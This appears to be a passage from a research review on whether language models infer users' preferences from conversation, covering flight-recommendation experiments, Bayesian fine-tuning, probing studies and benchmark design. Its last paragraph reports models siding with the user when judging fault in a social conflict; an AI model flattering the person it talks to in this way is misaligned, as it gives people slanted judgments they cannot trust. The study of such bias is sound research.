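Before the choice, the probability that the user would pick the fast flight from such a pair was 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. Afterwards it is 0.33 × 0.1 + 0.67 × 0.8 ≈ 0.57, so the assistant should now recommend the fast flight. A second choice of the same kind would raise the probability that the user is time-minded to 0.94.

The ideal reasoner in the flight task does the same with 624 kinds of user, all equally likely at the start. The simulated users never make mistakes, so each choice rules out every set of weights that would have led to a different choice.

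### Accuracy after one round and after five

The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
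| People | 39 | 47 |
| Ideal reasoner | 58 | 81 |

The human figures come from 720 participants who advised 48 of the simulated users. The participants made recommendations only for the flights in the conversation, so the comparison with the models is rough.

A model can score a little above 33% without learning anything. If three flights differ only in price, nobody who cares about price wants the middle one, so always picking the cheapest would satisfy half of those users. However, no rule that ignores the conversation can average more than 50%. Every user has an exact opposite among the 624, whose least favorite flight is that user's favorite, so a fixed recommendation can please at most one of the two.

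Llama 3 70B's 58% is above that limit, so it must have used the choices it was shown. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 51% is too close to the limit to support the same conclusion, though its score rose over the rounds. The three smallest models hardly improved. Gemma 2 9B did no better when it was given 30 rounds instead of five, asked to reason step by step, or given the features as plain numbers.

These are older models that did not reason at length before answering. GPT-6 Astra consistently followed the average scores in its history, so a current model might do much better here.

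Some models also evidently learned more about the user than their low recommendation scores showed, an example of the behavioral silence described at the start. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then had software choose flights from those ratings. Gemini's recommendations were correct 51% of the time when it chose flights itself and 57% when the software used its ratings. For Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. *BED-LLM (2025)* reports a different problem, that a model's stated beliefs are often inconsistent with answers already in the conversation.

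### Real travelers

Qiu and colleagues then asked 500 people to state their own preferences and choose flights. The models without extra training did well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Most participants wanted cheap flights, so a guess based on the average traveler was often right.

To check this explanation, Qiu and colleagues kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched those the participants had reported. Gemma 2 9B scored about 60% on this group, compared with 37% on all 624 simulated users. The model and the task were the same, so the difference came from testing it on more typical users.

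Gemma did worse the further a user's preferences were from its own starting beliefs. Its accuracy fell by about 10 points per unit of distance, on a scale that ran to about 2. The ideal reasoner, which started without favoring any set of preferences, had no such drop. A later summary, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), gives the assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option as an example of the simple rules that models fall back on.

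Real people are also harder to predict than simulated users because they are less consistent. The participants' choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, so even the ideal reasoner did much worse with them. When Qiu and colleagues scored new flights by the stated preferences instead, untrained Gemma began with the highest accuracy, but its accuracy fell over the rounds as it saw more of the participants' choices.

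### Training on the ideal reasoner's guesses

Qiu and colleagues next trained three of the smaller models on sample conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the flight the ideal reasoner would have picked, which was often wrong in the early rounds. This training changes the weights, but a trained model still has to learn about each new user from the conversation.

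The table gives percentage accuracy. The last two columns are for hotel and shopping tasks that the models did not train on.

| Model and training | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels, round 5 | Shopping, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no extra training | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma, correct answers | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma, ideal reasoner's guesses | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama, no extra training | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
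| Llama, correct answers | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama, ideal reasoner's guesses | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen, no extra training | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen, correct answers | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen, ideal reasoner's guesses | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

Training on educated guesses worked better than training on correct answers, probably because nothing in the first round reveals what the user wants, so a model trained on correct answers has to imitate choices it can't predict. The ideal reasoner's guesses always follow from what the conversation has revealed so far. Gemma reached only 45% after training on correct answers with 40% replaced by random errors, so the ideal reasoner's mistakes alone don't explain the benefit.

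The trained models all scored above 50% on the flight task, so they must have used the conversation. The hotel task has the same structure, with features such as distance from downtown and rating. All three models trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses also scored above 50% on this task. When trained on correct answers, Gemma and Llama did too, but Qwen reached only 48%.

Shopping is a more demanding test of transfer because the products are real and a user might want a machine-washable shirt or gluten-free food. The trained models did much better than the originals but worse than models trained directly on shopping, which scored between 81% and 84%. Part of the lead over the originals appeared after one round, when trained Gemma scored 59% and the original 46%. Over the next four rounds, the trained model gained 14 points and the original 8. The early lead could reflect faster learning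 from the first choice or better shopping recommendations in general. Running the trained model with another shopper's history would help distinguish these explanations.

### Beliefs inside the trained models

A model could match the ideal reasoner's recommendations without maintaining similar beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined this in Qiu's Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. The model trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses agreed with that reasoner 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. The original model's agreement was close to chance.

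Linear probes are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Tsvilodub and colleagues used them to estimate the ideal reasoner's beliefs about the user. The probes could do this from the middle layers of both trained models, more accurately in the one trained on guesses, but not from the original model.

Finding a belief this way doesn't show that the model uses it, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the activations. They collected typical activations for users with a particular strong preference, such as a dislike of high prices, and blended them into another conversation. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the ideal reasoner's would and stayed the same otherwise. A model that never changed its recommendation would score around 50% on this test. The model trained on guesses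 scored 77%, and the one trained on correct answers scored 52%. Random activations of the same size had almost no effect.

Editing the model's belief is a version of counterfactual feedback inside the model, because the conversation stays the same and only the belief changes. The evidence is good but incomplete, because the edit had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens to work, and a change that large may alter more than one belief.

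The probes also help to explain why the model trained on correct answers did worse. It had information about the user that it didn't fully use. When software chose flights from the beliefs decoded from that model, agreement with the ideal reasoner rose from 69% to 78%. For the model trained on guesses, it rose only from 84% to 86%.

Another way to make beliefs visible is to train a model to write them down. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe (2026)*, a model that recommends films writes its estimate of the user's weights, then writes a score for every film the user hasn't seen, and recommends the one with the highest score. An experimenter could edit the written weights and check whether the recommendation changes to match.

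### Updating too little and too much

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model changed its beliefs by the right amount. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measured this in seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest test, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and gave a probability of heads after each. The correct probability follows the same rule as the open-minded learner's estimate in the first section. After 4 heads in 18 flips, for example, it is (1 + 4) / (2 + 18), or 25%. Small models tended to stay too close to 50%. Larger ones distinguished the coins better but often gave probabilities near 0% or 100% when the evidence supported a more moderate estimate.

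A second test was closer to learning preferences. Samanta and colleagues derived four types of user from a database of film ratings and told the model how each type rated each film on average. The model then saw 50 ratings from a new user and had to identify the user's type and predict the rating of one more film. Codes replaced the titles and genres, so knowing which films are popular did not help.

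The table shows how far the models' probabilities were from those of an ideal reasoner, on a scale where 0 means an exact match and 100 means no overlap.

| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user's type, but their predicted ratings were further from the ideal reasoner's. Overconfidence may be the reason, as with the coins. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one rating will be far from an ideal reasoner that spreads it over several. The ideal reasoner also had an advantage because it had information on how often each type gave each rating, while the models had only the averages. Their average error in stars generally fell or leveled off as ratings accumulated, so they did make some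 use of the history.

Telling a model which type it had inferred only sometimes improved its predictions. As in Tsvilodub's study, the model did not always use the information it had about a user.

### Another user's history

Researchers can't calculate the ideal answer for real users, so they often give the model another user's history and measure how much its accuracy drops. *PRIME (2025)* did this with 41 active users of an online forum, and every measure fell, even with the most similar user's profile. The paper concludes that its system captures individual users. But the test swapped both the written profile and the weights trained separately for each user, so the drop can't be attributed to learning from the prompt alone.

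A model may also do worse with another user's history simply because the topics are different, for example if one user reads about politics and the other about football. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*. Their system sorted news articles into 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the same user as history. A small trained component compressed this history for Qwen2.5-3B, whose weights stayed fixed.

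| What the system received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own history | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and similar in text | 78.4% |
| A similar user's history | 75.8% |
| A random user's history | 69.2% |
| No history, after training with histories | 74.5% |
| No history, after training without histories | 77.1% |

Always choosing the most common category would score 47.6%.

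A user's own history adds 2.3 points compared with a system trained to work without any history. Swapping in a random user's history gives a larger gap of 10.1 points, but 78% of that gap is harm from the misleading history, much as false hits misled the search in the gene screens. Topics account for much of that harm. When the system saw only the category labels of the six articles, the gap between the user's own labels and a random user's was still 8.7 points.

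The evidence is weaker still for new users. Among users who did not appear in training, accuracy with the user's own history was 0.65 points higher than with a similar user's (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2) and 0.8 points higher than with no history. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Swapping in a random user's history still lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, so a researcher who ran only that comparison would have reported a large personal effect that the other two did not detect.

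A small experiment on tagging films gave a similar result. Accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with none. Having some history helped, but whose it was made almost no difference, so this is an exposure effect.

### What a shopping history adds

The choice of incorrect options in a test can make a model look better at personalization than it is. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,648 shopping sessions collected from a video platform that also sells products. Each case contains a search, the user's history over the previous 60 days and the product the user bought. The model has to pick that product from a list of candidates.

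GPT-5.2 picked the right product 95.9% of the time when the other candidates were random products, but only 25.6% of the time when they were products the user had looked at in the same session. An unrelated product, such as shampoo in a search for clothes, is easy to rule out. Choosing among similar shirts requires knowing something about the buyer, or about which shirt most buyers prefer.

GPT-5.2 also scored 23.8% on the harder lists without any history, so 60 past records added only 1.8 points. With a more specific search, the history raised its score from 33.4% to 37.4%. A conventional recommender trained on shopping data gained much more from each user's history, improving from 14.1% to 25.9% on the vague searches. The records therefore contained useful information that GPT-5.2 mostly did not use or already had in another form. Yang and colleagues also report that users' own histories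 worked better than shuffled or counterfactual ones, which suggests that the small gains came at least partly from information about the individual user.

### Reversing a preference

Reversing a user's recorded choices is a more direct test, because the topics and items stay the same. *Using Context Is Not Enough (2026)* describes such a test for models that predict which of two responses a user will like. The experimenter swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some earlier pairs and asks for the same prediction again. The test includes only swaps where every user in the dataset who fits the new labels would prefer the opposite response. A model that follows the labels should therefore reverse its prediction each time.

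This condition matters because reversing a few labels doesn't always reverse the preference. Someone who picks a cheap, direct flight may care about price or about the number of stops. Reversing that one label doesn't show which of the two preferences has changed, so a model that kept its original prediction could be right.

Tests of this kind are still fairly rare. *UserToolBench (2026)*, a benchmark for assistants that must infer a user's habits from past conversations, leaves the systematic study of reversed preferences to future work.

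### Requirements for a claim of preference learning

These results suggest a stricter experiment. It needs pairs of users with opposite preferences who see exactly the same options, so that their histories differ only in which options they chose. The model then recommends from new options that force a choice between the two preferences, such as a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. Each user gets recommendations based on their own history and on their opposite's. With two options per choice, different strategies give different scores:

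| What the model does | Own history | Opposite user's history |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends what most people like | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the topics in the history | 50% | 50% |
| Infers the preference correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 20% |

Testing a model with an opposite user's history is much more sensitive than testing it with a random user's. Suppose again that 75% of users want cheap flights, and that a model infers preferences perfectly. Given a random user's history, it will be right whenever the two users agree, which happens with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. Its accuracy falls only from 100% to 62.5%, even though it followed the wrong history completely. Given an opposite user's history, its accuracy would fall to zero.

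The experiment should also report results for atypical users separately. In that same population, a model that always recommends the cheap flight scores 75% overall, but 100% on typical users and 0% on the rest. The experiment needs new options because a model could otherwise succeed by repeating an earlier choice. It should also use new users, at least if any part of the system was trained on user histories, since Romanova's system did better with users it had already seen.

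The flight task meets most of these requirements. It includes atypical and opposite users and tests the models on new flights. It has no swapped histories, but the 50% limit serves much of the same purpose, because a model can exceed it only by using the user's choices.

Even a model that passes might be using a shallow rule, such as recommending flights that resemble the ones the user picked before. A harder test would change the product partway through. After five rounds of choosing flights, the same user could ask for a hotel, where a dislike of high prices still applies but similarity to past flights is little help. In Qiu's hotel test, each conversation instead starts with a new user and a history of hotel choices.

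### Inferring, repeating and adopting a preference

In the flight task, the model has to infer the user's preferences from their choices. If the user says "I prefer short flights", the model only has to read the sentence, and repeating it later is not evidence of inference.

Acting on a stated preference is a separate skill, and small models can lack it. When Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the ideal reasoner's estimate of the user's preferences in words, its recommendations were right only 38% of the time. Software that chose flights using the ratings Gemma gave after reading the same estimate was right 62% of the time. Gemma had absorbed much of the description but failed to apply it in its recommendations.

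*Right vs. Right (2024)* compared statements with examples in ethical dilemmas between two worthwhile values. It measured how often models abandoned their first choice when the prompt favored the other value, and found that conveying a value consistently took about five examples. How readily the models switched also depended on which values were in conflict, so a result for one preference may not hold for another.

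A model can infer and apply a preference without adopting it as a goal. The instructions in the flight task are to recommend what the user wants, so the user's dislike of high prices is only a fact that helps the model follow them. A model could predict that user's choices perfectly and still have no tendency to favor cheap flights in any other situation.

To test for such a tendency, an experimenter could let the model learn that a user wants cheap flights, then have the user ask for a flight for a colleague who cares only about speed. A model that has only inferred the user's preference should recommend the fast flight, while one that has adopted it should still favor cheap flights. However, a model that was just slow to drop old information would also favor cheap flights. As a control, the model could read the user's choices as a record of someone else's bookings, with no instruction to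 help that person. This would show how much of the bias toward cheap flights comes from the text alone.

One BayesBench experiment used a similar control. Models judged who was at fault in a social conflict, getting the facts either from a text or in conversation with one of the people involved. In conversation, they were less likely to blame that person, especially early on, though the larger models corrected much of this bias as more facts came in. The models sided with the user whether the person was apologetic, defensive or neutral, so the bias didn't require inferring what that particular person wanted.
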